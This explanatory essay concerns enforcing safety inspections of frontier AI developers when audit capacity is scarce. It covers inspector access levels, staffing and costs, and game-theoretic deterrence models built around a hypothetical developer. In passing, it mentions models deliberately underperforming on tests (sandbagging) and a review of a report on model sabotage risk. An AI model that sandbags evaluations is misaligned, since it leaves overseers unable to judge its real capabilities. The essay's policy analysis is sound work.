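# Enforcing safety inspections of frontier AI when audit capacity is limited

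## What is a safety inspection of a frontier AI developer, and why can so few be done?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training a model takes weeks or months of computation on many chips. This training run sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The boundary of the frontier is partly a convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, whether they train a model from scratch or greatly extend an existing one.

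A safety inspection is a check, by a public authority or others acting on its behalf, of whether a developer follows the rules. The European Union, California and New York have recently adopted such rules, which mostly address the misuse of models for cyberattacks or weapons, unintended model behavior, and model theft. Although there are only a handful of companies to inspect, inspections are difficult because each company has a great deal to examine and few people outside the industry can make sense of it.

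### One release and the checks on it

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, plans to release a model in six weeks. Its draft safety report claims that the model gives no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that filters would block requests for such help anyway.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, two biologists might put several hundred laboratory questions to Larkfield's model and score the answers. Larkfield's own staff can run an evaluation, and so can any outsider to whom the company gives access. An audit systematically checks the company's claims against evidence, and the auditor must be independent of the people who made the claims. Larkfield's auditor might rerun a sample of the biology tests, compare the results with the draft report, and ask who approved the release and on what grounds. An auditor from a private or non-profit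 body is usually called a third-party auditor.

An inspection can involve exactly the same work as an audit, but officials carry it out with legal authority and measure the company against a legal duty. They usually begin with a request for information, a formal written demand for documents or answers. A good evaluation score is therefore only part of the evidence that an audit or inspection needs.

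Supervision is continuous oversight by officials assigned to one firm. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes it as combining wide powers to gather information with discretion to act on what officials find. The approach is based on bank supervision, in which supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at all levels, examine new products before release and require changes. A supervisor at Larkfield would have known about the new model before its training run began and would still be there a year after release, whereas an inspector leaves after reporting. Wills concedes that officials can use so much discretion arbitrarily, and that those who work with one industry for years may become too deferential to it.

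### What an inspector would examine

Larkfield, like any real developer, has more than one model. Besides the model in its safety report, it has a smaller and cheaper version, a variant with looser restrictions for a government customer, and a research model that its engineers use with wider permissions than any customer gets. An inspector could judge the model in the report correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", one of four ways they list in which a sound finding about one part can mislead about the whole. They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and its decision-making.

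How much an inspector can find out depends on access, which comes in levels.

| Access | What the inspector gets | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Public papers | Safety reports, company policies, outside research | Test conditions, and whatever the company left out |
| Queries ("black box") | The model's answers to the inspector's own questions | How the model arrived at them |
| Partial view inside ("grey box") | Also the model's written reasoning, output probabilities, some internal activity | The full weights and design |
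| Full view inside ("white box") | Also the weights, the design and all internal activity | What the company has done with the model, and its other models |
| Documents, data and staff ("outside the box") | Training data, code, logs, meeting records, interviews, versions without safeguards | Whatever nobody recorded or everybody conceals |

Full access to the model includes partial access, which includes query access. Access to documents and staff is separate from these levels, so an inspector may have the weights without knowing who approved the release, or the reverse.

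The inspector starts with computing power and data, because they show what the company has trained. Nobody can discover an undisclosed training run by questioning the finished model, so the inspector needs records of which chips ran which job, and has to reconcile what Larkfield declared with what the machines logged. A gap in the records may mean that the company is hiding something, or that it doesn't know what its own chips were doing. The inspector also needs samples of the training data, because if the test questions were in it, a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

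To test what a model is capable of, inspectors need a version with minimal safeguards, which developers call "helpful-only". The public version refuses dangerous requests, so an inspector who can only send it queries cannot tell refusal from inability. Preferably, inspectors can also train the model further to see what it could be made to do. Models may also underperform in a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and access to the model's internals helps inspectors look for it. However much access inspectors have, the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model is capable of.

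Testing safeguards requires nearly the opposite arrangement. The inspector needs the system exactly as customers use it, with its filters, monitoring and connected tools, because a small change in a filter setting can alter what gets through. A special account for inspectors can even be a handicap, because it would not show whether Larkfield notices a criminal who splits one harmful job into innocent-looking pieces across five ordinary accounts. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, add that checking the monitoring shows whether the company would catch a successful attack, but not how often attacks succeed. The inspector has to attack the model as well to find that out.

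Querying a model gives an inspector no information about how well its weights are protected. The inspector needs to see the networks, storage, access logs and buildings, and to have specialists try to break in. A company can defend its public product well but its training cluster poorly, and someone who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's filters. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have had AI research secrets stolen, and think there are probably more.

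Larkfield's engineers may have been using the new model for months before its release. An inspector can learn about this use from internal deployment lists, computing records and interviews, but not from a customer's account. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks mostly did not cover internal use. Standing access would make the most difference here because, as Wills points out, supervisors could learn of a jump in capability while it was still known only inside the company.

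Last, the inspector asks who could have stopped the release, what they had read, and whether anyone overruled them. Because minutes, release checklists and interviews are enough to answer these questions, this part of the inspection takes the least work and is the easiest to overrate. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit bureau that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, so an inspector who read only the procedures would have judged it too favorably.

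### Why audit capacity is short

Audit capacity is the staff, expertise, access, computing power and time available for inspections and audits. Having more of one does little to make up for a lack of another. For example, full access to a model's weights is of little use to an office with nobody who can analyse them.

The first limit is staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, across non-profits and government institutes. As of January 2026, their figures were 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, both non-profits that test models, and over 100 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, with substantially fewer at its American counterpart. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), estimates that a demanding examination of a model or its security can take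 up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. If officials wanted to cover four threats at Larkfield, they could need 48 people for one model. If the world has 300 specialists, six such examinations at once would occupy nearly all of them. Fewer people might be enough, since a dozen is a rough ceiling and one person can work on two threats, but most of these specialists already have other work. According to the same study, a large jurisdiction would probably need hundreds of auditing staff of its own.

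Expertise is scarcer than headcount suggests, because inspections need machine-learning engineers, security testers, biologists and people who know how to audit an organisation. The developers want many of the same people and pay more. Many people with the right knowledge hold shares in a frontier company, which is a conflict of interest, but excluding them all could leave too few candidates. Wills thinks governments can still recruit by offering public service and real decision-making power. The British institute's staff numbers give this view some support, but they are evidence from only one well-funded government, whose institute has £66 million a year.

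Access is scarce because the material is secret, often for good reason. Weights and training methods are very valuable to competitors and foreign states, and each outsider who receives them adds to the risk of a leak. Wills lists supervisors as a likely target for hackers. Export controls may also prevent some foreign nationals from seeing certain information. One workaround is to have inspectors work on the company's premises, using machines it has issued. Anthropic and the British institute have also tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the test questions, but so far only on small systems outside commercial use.

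At the start of 2026, outside testers mostly had query access, and only with the developer's agreement. METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models went unusually far. METR read an unredacted version of a relevant safety document and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. But according to Gomez and colleagues, the review relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed assumptions, with little direct inspection of the sensitive evidence behind them. An inspector with legal powers does not need the developer's consent, but the risk of leaks is the same.

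Serious testing takes a lot of computing power because a large model must be run many thousands of times, and outside testers have a fraction of the developers' budget for this. Brundage and colleagues also report mundane obstacles: very low limits on the number of queries, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and providers that switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. They guess, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels costs $300,000 to $600,000, that a deeper one lasting months costs $1 million or more, and that continuous access would cost several million a year. A rich country can afford such sums, so money looks like a weaker constraint than people. These estimates call for some caution because several of the contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing.

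Finally, Larkfield's six weeks would be generous, because outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks and often get days. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, of one major model release roughly every 110 days. An internal audit function normally reviews even its high-risk areas only once a year, or about once every three releases. A narrow review with limited assurance is quicker but still takes six to eight weeks, or 40 to 50 per cent of the time between releases. Developers also change their systems between releases, and an update in the middle of a test can make the earlier results worthless. Lines of responsibility change slowly enough to be inspected yearly, so time is short mostly for tests of the models and their safeguards.

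### Few companies, many models

A factory inspectorate can visit only some of its thousands of sites, but the sites resemble one another, the rules are old, and an inspector can see whether a machine has its safety guard. An authority inspecting frontier AI could plausibly visit every developer every year and still leave most of their models and training runs unexamined. Sampling is also harder because drawing models at random requires a complete list, which the company holds.

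Aviation and nuclear power are closer comparisons. Stein and colleagues scored a set of regulated industries from 1 to 3 on features such as uncertainty about the risks, possible harm to outsiders, the sensitivity of the information and how few firms there are. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Public officials tend to do more of the checking themselves in the industries with the highest scores. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, so it could rank below power-grid security or above nuclear-plant cybersecurity. The scores date from 2024 and rely on rough proxies, so they support the comparison but don't settle it.

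AI inspectors lack the agreed idea of good practice that aviation and nuclear inspectors have. Organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability, and there is no agreement on how large a change to a model should trigger a new review. Testers often don't state what separates a pass from a fail. According to Brundage and colleagues, the laws so far generally require a developer to have a safety policy but prescribe little of its content. An inspector at Larkfield could establish that the company had broken its own policy. If the company had followed a weak policy, the inspector would have much less basis for a finding and would probably spend a good part of those six weeks arguing about the standard.

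## How likely must detection be before breaking the rules stops paying?

A company that cares only about money will break a safety rule when it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) builds a general theory of law enforcement on this comparison. The theory covers tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as burglary, and assumes that offenders have ordinary motives but stand to gain and lose different amounts from other people. It probably fits companies better than burglars, because companies employ people to estimate gains and losses.

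### The deterrence condition

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, earns $40 billion a year. The rules require outside testers to check whether each new model can help with biological weapons. If Larkfield skipped the tests, it could release its model two months earlier and earn an extra $300 million. We call this gain G.

Whether skipping the tests pays depends on four other quantities. The inspection probability p is the chance that the regulator inspects this release, and the detection rate d is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there. F is the fine. L is whatever else Larkfield loses when the regulator catches it, such as sales in a market that bars the model. In Becker's version the offender keeps the gain in any case and pays the penalty only on conviction. Compared with complying, Larkfield then expects to make

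G − p × d × (F + L)

and it complies when

p × d × (F + L) ≥ G.

If the law caps the fine at 3 per cent of yearly revenue, as the European Union's AI Act does, Larkfield can be fined at most $1.2 billion. The regulator inspects one release in five (p = 0.2) and finds half of the violations in the releases it inspects (d = 0.5), so the chance of catching a violation is 10 per cent. The expected fine is therefore at most $120 million, well below the $300 million gain. Even if inspectors found every violation in those releases, the expected fine would be at most $240 million, so improving their skill would not be enough to make breaking the rules unprofitable.

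If the authorities also keep the model off the market until the tests are done, Larkfield loses another $2 billion. The expected loss rises to 0.1 × $3.2 billion, or $320 million, and complying becomes the better choice. But if inspectors find 45 per cent of violations instead of 50, the expected loss is $288 million and Larkfield skips the tests. It also skips them if inspectors find 50 per cent but the authorities keep the model off the market in only half of the cases they detect, because the expected loss is then $220 million.

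The condition changes if Larkfield loses the gain when it is caught. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) model inspections this way in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, where a violator gets either the gain or the penalty, but not both. If false alarms are ignored, Larkfield then complies when p × d is at least G / (G + F + L).

| What Larkfield loses on detection | Total loss | Chance of detection needed | Inspection probability needed if d = 0.5 |
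|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1.2 billion | 25% | 50% |
| Fine and the gain | $1.5 billion | 20% | 40% |
| Fine and market restriction | $3.2 billion | 9.4% | 18.8% |
| Fine, market restriction and the gain | $3.5 billion | 8.6% | 17.1% |

Forfeiture helps most when the other penalties are small, but it is hard to arrange in this industry. A court can take away two months of profit, but it can't easily take back the customers who signed up in that time or what the engineers learned from them. Becker's version is therefore safer to plan with.

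Becker also explains why governments are tempted to inspect little and punish hard. Inspectors cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it and costs society almost nothing. If offenders respond only to the probability of conviction multiplied by the penalty, the cheapest policy is an enormous fine with a near-zero chance of conviction. But judges and juries, he notes, may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. The law or companies' limited liability also usually caps the penalty. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, a study of how to stop people from faking the information on which an algorithm judges them, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) cap the penalty in their model because otherwise the best detection probability could fall to zero.

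When a legislature caps the penalty, it in effect also decides how many inspections are needed. If the cap were 1.5 per cent and Larkfield faced no market restriction, the regulator would have to inspect every release to make compliance more profitable than breaking the rules. A regulator that can inspect only a few releases therefore needs large penalties.

Two policies with the same expected penalty may not deter equally. In Becker's theory, a risk-averse offender responds more to a harsher penalty and a risk-loving one to a higher probability of punishment. He cites data on seven American felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect, which implies that those offenders liked risk. It is unclear whether frontier developers do. Executives whose shares pay off mainly if the company wins the race may act as if they do, which would be a reason to spend on inspections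 before raising fines. Another reason is that false accusations do more damage when penalties are severe. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an enforcer who doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts it prefers milder penalties and more detection.

### When the regulator also chooses

So far p has been fixed. In practice the regulator decides whether an inspection is worth its cost, which depends on how likely it thinks a violation is. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early arms-control negotiations. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the subject from arms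 control to other fields where inspection is mandatory.

The simplest version has one period. An inspection costs the regulator c, and detecting a violation is worth B to it. Larkfield and the regulator choose at the same time, neither knowing what the other will do.

| | Larkfield complies | Larkfield violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Regulator −c; Larkfield 0 | Regulator dB − c; Larkfield G − d(F + L) |
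| Regulator does not inspect | Regulator 0; Larkfield 0 | Regulator 0; Larkfield G |

The regulator's payoffs in the right-hand column leave out the harm from an undetected violation, and B is what the regulator saves by detecting a violation.

If inspecting is worthwhile when Larkfield is sure to violate, and Larkfield complies when inspection is certain, the two sides cannot settle on fixed choices. If Larkfield always complies, the regulator stops inspecting to save money. Larkfield then violates, the regulator resumes inspecting, and Larkfield goes back to complying. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both act unpredictably.

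To find it, let Larkfield violate with probability q. An inspection then brings the regulator q × d × B on average and costs c. The regulator is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so

q = c / (dB).

Larkfield, for its part, is willing to randomise only if the expected penalty equals the gain, so

p = G / (d(F + L)).

If an inspection costs $5 million and a detection is worth $100 million to the regulator, Larkfield breaks the rules in 10 per cent of its releases. If Larkfield loses $3.2 billion when it is caught, the regulator inspects 18.75 per cent of releases. Larkfield doesn't have to choose at random, as long as the regulator's best estimate of the chance of a violation, given everything it knows, is one in ten.

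The fine appears only in the formula for p, the regulator's inspection rate. If the legislature doubles the fine to $2.4 billion, the inspection rate falls from 18.75 to 13.6 per cent, and Larkfield still violates the rules 10 per cent of the time, because the less frequent inspections exactly offset the harsher penalty. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion about penalties in general in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* (1990).

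*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same paradox in a model where one AI system answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. In equilibrium, the share of bad answers depends on the auditor's rewards and costs, not on the penalty for a bad answer. The auditor is also penalised for flagging a good answer, which makes it less willing to audit. A regulator may be in the same position. If inspecting a compliant company cost the regulator another $5 million in political trouble, Larkfield's violation rate would rise from 10 to about 18 per cent.

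According to this model, a government that wants fewer violations should raise the regulator's payoff from inspecting. If it halves the cost of an inspection, violations fall to 5 per cent. Better detection tools that raise d from 0.5 to 0.8 reduce violations to 6.25 per cent and also cut the share of releases that need inspecting to about 12 per cent. A higher fine can also reduce violations if the regulator keeps the money, because B then grows with F.

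All this assumes that the regulator has enough staff to inspect at the equilibrium rate, which is doubtful for frontier AI. If it can inspect only 20 per cent of releases and the only penalty is a $1.2 billion fine, it falls short of the 50 per cent required, and Larkfield violates every time. Adding the $2 billion market restriction lowers the required rate to 18.75 per cent, which the regulator can meet, and violations fall from every release to one in ten. A harsher penalty therefore reduces violations when the regulator has too few staff to deter them without it. Once the regulator has enough staff, a harsher penalty only reduces inspections. An AI inspectorate is more likely to have too few staff, in which case Tsebelis's paradox is a poor argument against raising its fines.

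*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), by Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker, reports two laboratory experiments with inspection games. Harsher punishment made the inspectors inspect less, as the equilibrium predicts, but it also made the other players offend less, which the equilibrium does not predict. They argue that people don't fully work out how their opponents will adapt. It is uncertain whether this carries over to a company with lawyers, economists and months to think. There is also a theoretical reason not to take the exact percentages too literally. Agarwal and colleagues point out that players who adjust gradually will not in general settle at the mixed equilibrium in their model. Real enforcement might look more like years of lax inspection and sudden crackdowns than a steady 18.75 per cent.

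Dresher's original game spreads a limited number of inspections over several periods, and the company can count the inspector's visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version of it. In an example with three releases and one inspection, the inspector never misses a violation, and the company plans one violation and would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from succeeding. The inspector should examine the first release with probability one quarter. If the inspection is still unused, the inspector should examine the second release with probability one third, and then the last with certainty. The company's expected profit is half of what a successful violation would bring. The inspector can follow this schedule without knowing whether the company has already committed an undetected violation. The schedule's weakness is that a company that sees the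 only inspection used on the first release can break the rules on the next two without being caught.

### What a regulator gains by committing itself

In the one-period game, the regulator loses because Larkfield knows the regulator would stop inspecting if everybody complied. A regulator that can commit to an inspection policy in advance avoids this problem. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader announces a strategy and sticks to it, and a follower picks the best response.

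If the regulator announces that it will inspect 19 per cent of releases, chosen at random, Larkfield's expected loss from skipping the tests is $304 million. This exceeds the $300 million it would gain, so it complies every time. The regulator inspects almost exactly as often as in the equilibrium without commitment, but violations fall from 10 per cent to zero. If an undetected violation does $400 million of harm, commitment reduces the regulator's expected loss per release from $40 million to slightly under $1 million, which is the cost of the inspections.

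This result also holds in games with several periods. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who can commit to a random schedule uses the same one as an inspector who can't, but with commitment the inspected party acts legally for as long as inspections remain. The whole benefit comes from the inspected party's belief that the inspector will keep to the schedule.

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, apply the idea to a case with several possible violations. Their main example is a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without good reason but can audit only one record at a time. The hospital commits to a probability of audit for each record and a level of punishment. The employee, who knows both, targets the record with the highest expected payoff. To find its best policy, the hospital works out, for each record, the best policy under which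 the employee would choose that record, then compares the results. Commitment leaves the hospital better off than any equilibrium of the game without commitment. Commitment also suits settings where people learn audit policies by observing them, because the policy still works when everyone knows it.

The audit probabilities in this model cannot add up to more than the available capacity, so a small inspectorate may be unable to deter every violation. Larkfield might also be able to gain $150 million by understating the size of a training run. With the same penalties and detection rate, deterring that violation requires an inspection probability of 9.4 per cent. If each inspection covers only one violation, adding the 18.75 per cent needed for skipped tests brings the total to about 28 per cent. The regulator has staff for only 20 per cent. Announcing 28 per cent would not help, because Larkfield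 can tell from the number of inspectors that the regulator could not carry out that many inspections.

Blocki and colleagues also assume that punishment harms the party that imposes it. In a hospital, for example, heavy fines create a fearful workplace. For AI, the problem arises with the market restriction, which hurts every business that has built something on Larkfield's model. If Larkfield expects the authorities to back down when those businesses complain, it will expect to lose much less than $2 billion, and deterrence in the example depends on nearly the full amount.

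Avenhaus and Okada study an inspector who announces the test procedure in advance and sometimes accuses an innocent party. False alarms weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. Suppose Larkfield complies but still faces a 3 per cent chance that inspectors wrongly fail its model and keep it off the market, again at a cost of $2 billion. Complying then costs $60 million on average, so the expected penalty needed to deter a violation rises to $360 million, more than the $320 million in the example. Inspectors who respond to pressure by failing more models could therefore reduce compliance, unless they also catch more real violations.

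Commitment is hard to sustain because, once Larkfield complies, every inspection costs $5 million and finds nothing. A regulator with other urgent work will want to skip a few, and so will a finance ministry looking for savings. If Larkfield foresees this, the announcement has no effect and the two sides are back in the game without commitment. A regulator is more believable if a statute sets a minimum number of inspections, if it draws the targets in public, or if it has already hired the inspectors on long contracts, so that cancelling an inspection saves little. It should announce the rate and the method of selection but keep the names of the models secret until the inspectors arrive, or Larkfield will comply only on those models.

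### Do the assumptions fit frontier AI?

The most doubtful number in the example is the $300 million gain. With a detection rate of 50 per cent and a total loss of $3.2 billion if caught, a violator would lose $1.6 billion on average even if every release were inspected. If a two-month lead is worth more than that, which is 4 per cent of Larkfield's revenue, no frequency of inspection will deter it. Being first could plausibly be worth that much if early customers stay, or if the model helps to build its successor. The value of a lead also depends on what rivals do. If Larkfield believes that its competitors are running the required tests, it can run them too and keep its place, but if it believes they are skipping them, it has more reason to skip them too, because complying means falling behind. An inspection rate that is enough to sustain compliance when everybody complies can therefore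 be too low when nobody does.

Delay weakens deterrence further, because the gain arrives at once and the penalty comes only after an investigation and probably an appeal. Avenhaus and Okada account for timing in a version of their model where the inspector prefers early detection and the inspected party prefers late detection. If Larkfield pays its $3.2 billion three years after the release and discounts the future at 15 per cent a year, the loss is equivalent to $2.1 billion today. The expected penalty is then $210 million, which is too little to stop Larkfield from skipping the tests.

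A penalty tied to revenue also deters some companies less than others. A younger developer with revenue of $2 billion faces a maximum fine of $60 million, or an expected fine of $6 million at the same rate of inspection, but overtaking Larkfield might be worth far more than $300 million to it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a uniform audit rate deters only those with the most to lose. They regard this as the best outcome for an enforcer with a limited budget. If they are right, remaining violations don't prove that the audits have failed. That reasoning fits loan applications better than frontier AI, where a single undeterred developer could do most of the damage.

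Some possible harms are larger than any fine a company could pay, and a fine is of little use after a catastrophe. In the inspection game, the prospect of such harms keeps violations rare only if the regulator treats the harm as its own loss and has the staff to act on it. Under those conditions, if detecting a violation averts $10 billion of harm, B is $10 billion and the equilibrium violation rate falls to one in a thousand. But most officials answer for a budget and a caseload. For the gravest risks, it is safer to make the tests a condition of release, so that inspectors can stop a model before it does harm instead of relying on the fear of a fine.

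The detection rate is another guess. Inspectors would probably notice if an outside test report were missing. They are much less likely to notice that a model underperformed on purpose, or that a company tested a weaker version than the one it released. With d at 10 per cent, the regulator would have to inspect 94 per cent of releases to deter Larkfield, even with the market restriction. A violation also counts as detected only if the finding survives in court, and there are still few agreed standards for frontier AI. Companies can also lower the detection rate themselves. Dresher already allowed for the inspected side tampering with the population that inspectors sample from, and an AI developer holds the only complete list of its own models and training runs.

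People other than inspectors can also expose violations. Blocki and colleagues assume that journalists or government bodies discover the ones the auditor misses. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an employee or a reporter exposes Larkfield without an inspection, the total chance of exposure rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent. The expected loss with the market restriction is then $464 million, which widens the margin well beyond the earlier $20 million. With the fine alone, the expected loss is only $174 million, so leaks at this rate don't make up for a penalty that is too small.

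Many companies comply without calculating whether breaking the rules would pay. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* remarks that, in inspections generally, the inspected party behaves legally in the vast majority of cases. Becker's theory allows for this with a separate variable for a person's willingness to break the law, which education can change. A frontier developer may run its biology tests because its staff would otherwise resign, its large customers ask for the results, or its managers fear what the model could do.

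Such companies lower the regulator's costs but do not necessarily improve safety. Suppose the regulator believes that 40 per cent of developers would cheat if it paid. In the game without commitment, those developers cheat in a quarter of their releases, so the average violation rate is 10 per cent, as before. If the regulator believes that only 5 per cent would cheat, an inspection brings in $2.5 million on average and costs $5 million, so the regulator stops inspecting and those developers cheat every time. Its loss would then average $20 million per release. Keeping to the announced 19 per cent inspection rate would have deterred them for about $1 million per release, but the regulator would have to defend that spending to a ministry that had hardly ever seen a violation.

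## Can a regulator deter with inspections it may be unable to carry out?

Larkfield may doubt the regulator's ability to keep to an announced inspection rate as well as its willingness. The specialists the regulator meant to hire may have joined a developer, or a court may be delaying its access to the weights. Larkfield would find it hard to tell inability from unwillingness, because no inspector arrives in either case. A stronger reason to inspect may make the regulator more willing, but it won't help if the regulator lacks the staff.

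### What the regulator announces

If the head of an agency says in a speech that it will use its powers if necessary, Larkfield learns very little, because nothing that happens later can prove her wrong and an agency with no inspectors could issue the same warning. A programme with dates is easier to check. If the agency promises four inspections of biological testing by the end of June, anyone can count them in July. A notice to a named firm is probably the announcement most likely to change what that firm does before the inspectors come, and the firm will certainly know if they don't. But competitors can then guess that the inspectors will be busy elsewhere.

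A regulator would do better to announce how many inspections it will carry out and by when, but not the exact days. *Timing of Inspections Predictable*, a theoretical paper, finds that periodic inspections are best when the inspected party's work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best when it mainly delays breakdowns. Safety testing is meant to prevent breakdowns, so this finding favours random inspections.

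A government can also pass a law and delay its penalties. South Korea did this with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026) reported the day before, in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, that the government is granting a grace period of at least one year from fact-finding investigations and fines. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, says corrective orders are suspended too. Officials are concentrating on consultation and education instead, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The Ministry of Science and ICT can still investigate in exceptional cases, according to the US International Trade Administration. *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance* (Chung, 2026) still gave the length as one year in June 2026, so companies can expect hardly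 any investigations before late January 2027.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The fines will not deter a large developer afterwards either. Chambers' legal guide *Fintech 2026* puts the maximum fine for failing to tell users about high-impact AI at 30 million won (about $21,000), which Larkfield earns in about 17 seconds. Refusing a government inspection is also a violation, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), but if the fine is similar, a company with something serious to hide might willingly pay it.

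The Korean approach has one advantage over quietly failing to inspect. During a declared moratorium, a well-staffed ministry and an understaffed one behave alike, so companies learn nothing about capacity from the lack of investigations, and the ministry can use the year to hire. But there is hardly any deterrence during that year. The words "at least" also leave the end date unclear. If the spring of 2027 passes without an investigation, companies may not know whether the grace period is still running or the ministry lacks the staff to investigate.

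### How silence weakens the threat

Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, works out what a company should conclude when inspectors repeatedly fail to appear. He models one firm and one inspector that interact over many periods. The firm is either committed and always complies, for example because of internal rules the inspector can't influence, or strategic and complies only when doing so is in its interest. The inspector is either constrained, with a low probability of auditing that it can't raise, or functioning, with a choice between low and high effort. High effort makes an audit more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Each side knows its own type and can only assign probabilities to the other's.

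The firm and the inspector choose at the same time. Both then see whether an audit takes place and whether it finds a violation. The firm never learns how hard the inspector tried, and the inspector never learns of violations it missed. Audits miss some violations but never accuse a firm falsely. Lukyanov also assumes that a constrained inspector audits less often than a functioning one that makes little effort. A period without an audit ("audit silence") is therefore always evidence that the inspector is constrained.

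A simplified version shows how quickly the evidence can build up. Larkfield releases one model a year and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its regulator is constrained. A constrained regulator inspects in 10 per cent of years, and a functioning one at full effort inspects in 50 per cent. Larkfield therefore starts out expecting a 38 per cent chance of an inspection in the first year (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 50).

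Of 1,000 such regulators, 300 would be constrained. After three years, about 219 of the constrained regulators (300 × 0.9³) and about 88 of the functioning ones (700 × 0.5³) would not have inspected. If Larkfield has gone three years without an inspection, its regulator is one of these 307, and the chance that it is constrained is about 71 per cent.

| Silent years in a row | Chance that the regulator is constrained | Inspection probability Larkfield expects next year |
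|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 38% |
| 1 | 44% | 33% |
| 2 | 58% | 27% |
| 3 | 71% | 21% |
| 4 | 82% | 17% |

With the fine and market restriction assumed earlier, the regulator needs an inspection probability of at least 18.75 per cent to deter Larkfield from skipping the biology tests. Larkfield therefore complies through three years without an inspection and skips the tests after the fourth.

Both kinds of regulator are as likely to inspect in the fifth year as in the first, and only Larkfield's estimate has changed. A functioning regulator can't correct that estimate by trying harder, because it is already doing all it can and Larkfield sees only whether an inspection happens. Such a regulator has a one-in-sixteen chance of going four years in a row without an inspection. If that happens, Larkfield is wrong to skip the tests, since the true chance of an inspection is still 50 per cent, but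 it has no way of knowing this.

Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. Every strategic firm violates and every functioning inspector makes its maximum effort, but the audit rate that firms expect is too low to deter a violation in a single period. The inspector has no reason to give up, because it learns nothing new about the firm from a missed audit and so still thinks a violation is likely and an audit is worth the effort. Lukyanov proves that a long enough silence produces the trap in every equilibrium if the payoffs meet certain conditions and the inspector has not already become too confident that the firm is honest. He claims only that such a silence is possible.

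### What an inspection repairs

A single inspection restores much of the deterrence lost during years without one, even if the inspectors find nothing. In the example, a functioning regulator is five times as likely to inspect in a given year as a constrained one. If inspectors visit after four years without an inspection, Larkfield's estimate of the chance that the regulator is constrained falls from 82 to 47 per cent, and the inspection probability it expects rises from 17 to 31 per cent.

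An audit without a finding, which Lukyanov calls a clean audit, also changes what the inspector believes about the firm. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Larkfield is committed to complying, and assumes that otherwise it cheats every year. Its estimate rises to 33 per cent after one clean audit and 67 per cent after three, even if Larkfield cheated each time without being caught. Nothing later in the model lowers this estimate, because silence provides no evidence about the firm's conduct and a finding ends the game. A run of clean audits can therefore restore the threat of inspection while weakening the regulator's reason to carry it out. Lukyanov leaves open how the two sides would act in that situation.

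A more dependable remedy is a higher capacity floor, the lowest rate of inspection that a regulator can sustain even when it is constrained. Suppose a protected core staff lets a constrained regulator inspect in 20 per cent of years instead of 10, and the government offsets this by cutting the functioning regulator's rate from 50 to about 46 per cent. Larkfield still puts the chance of inspection at 38 per cent at the start, but after four years without one it now expects 28.5 per cent instead of 17. Its estimate falls less because a constrained regulator inspects more often, and because the two kinds of regulator now inspect at more similar rates, which makes a run of years without inspections weaker evidence that the regulator is constrained. A 20 per cent chance of inspection would deter Larkfield even if it knew the regulator was constrained, so it would not gain by skipping the tests,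 however long it went without an inspection.

Lukyanov proves that a higher floor slows the decline if the starting average stays the same and functioning inspectors keep trying hard. His case that society gains from this is narrower. In his numerical example, the floor rises from 10 to 10.6 per cent while the peak falls from 70 to 40 per cent, and the expected loss over two periods shrinks by only 0.16 per cent. An equal average also doesn't mean an equal budget, since keeping specialists on the payroll in bad years might cost more than the lower peak saves in good ones.

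### How far the model fits AI

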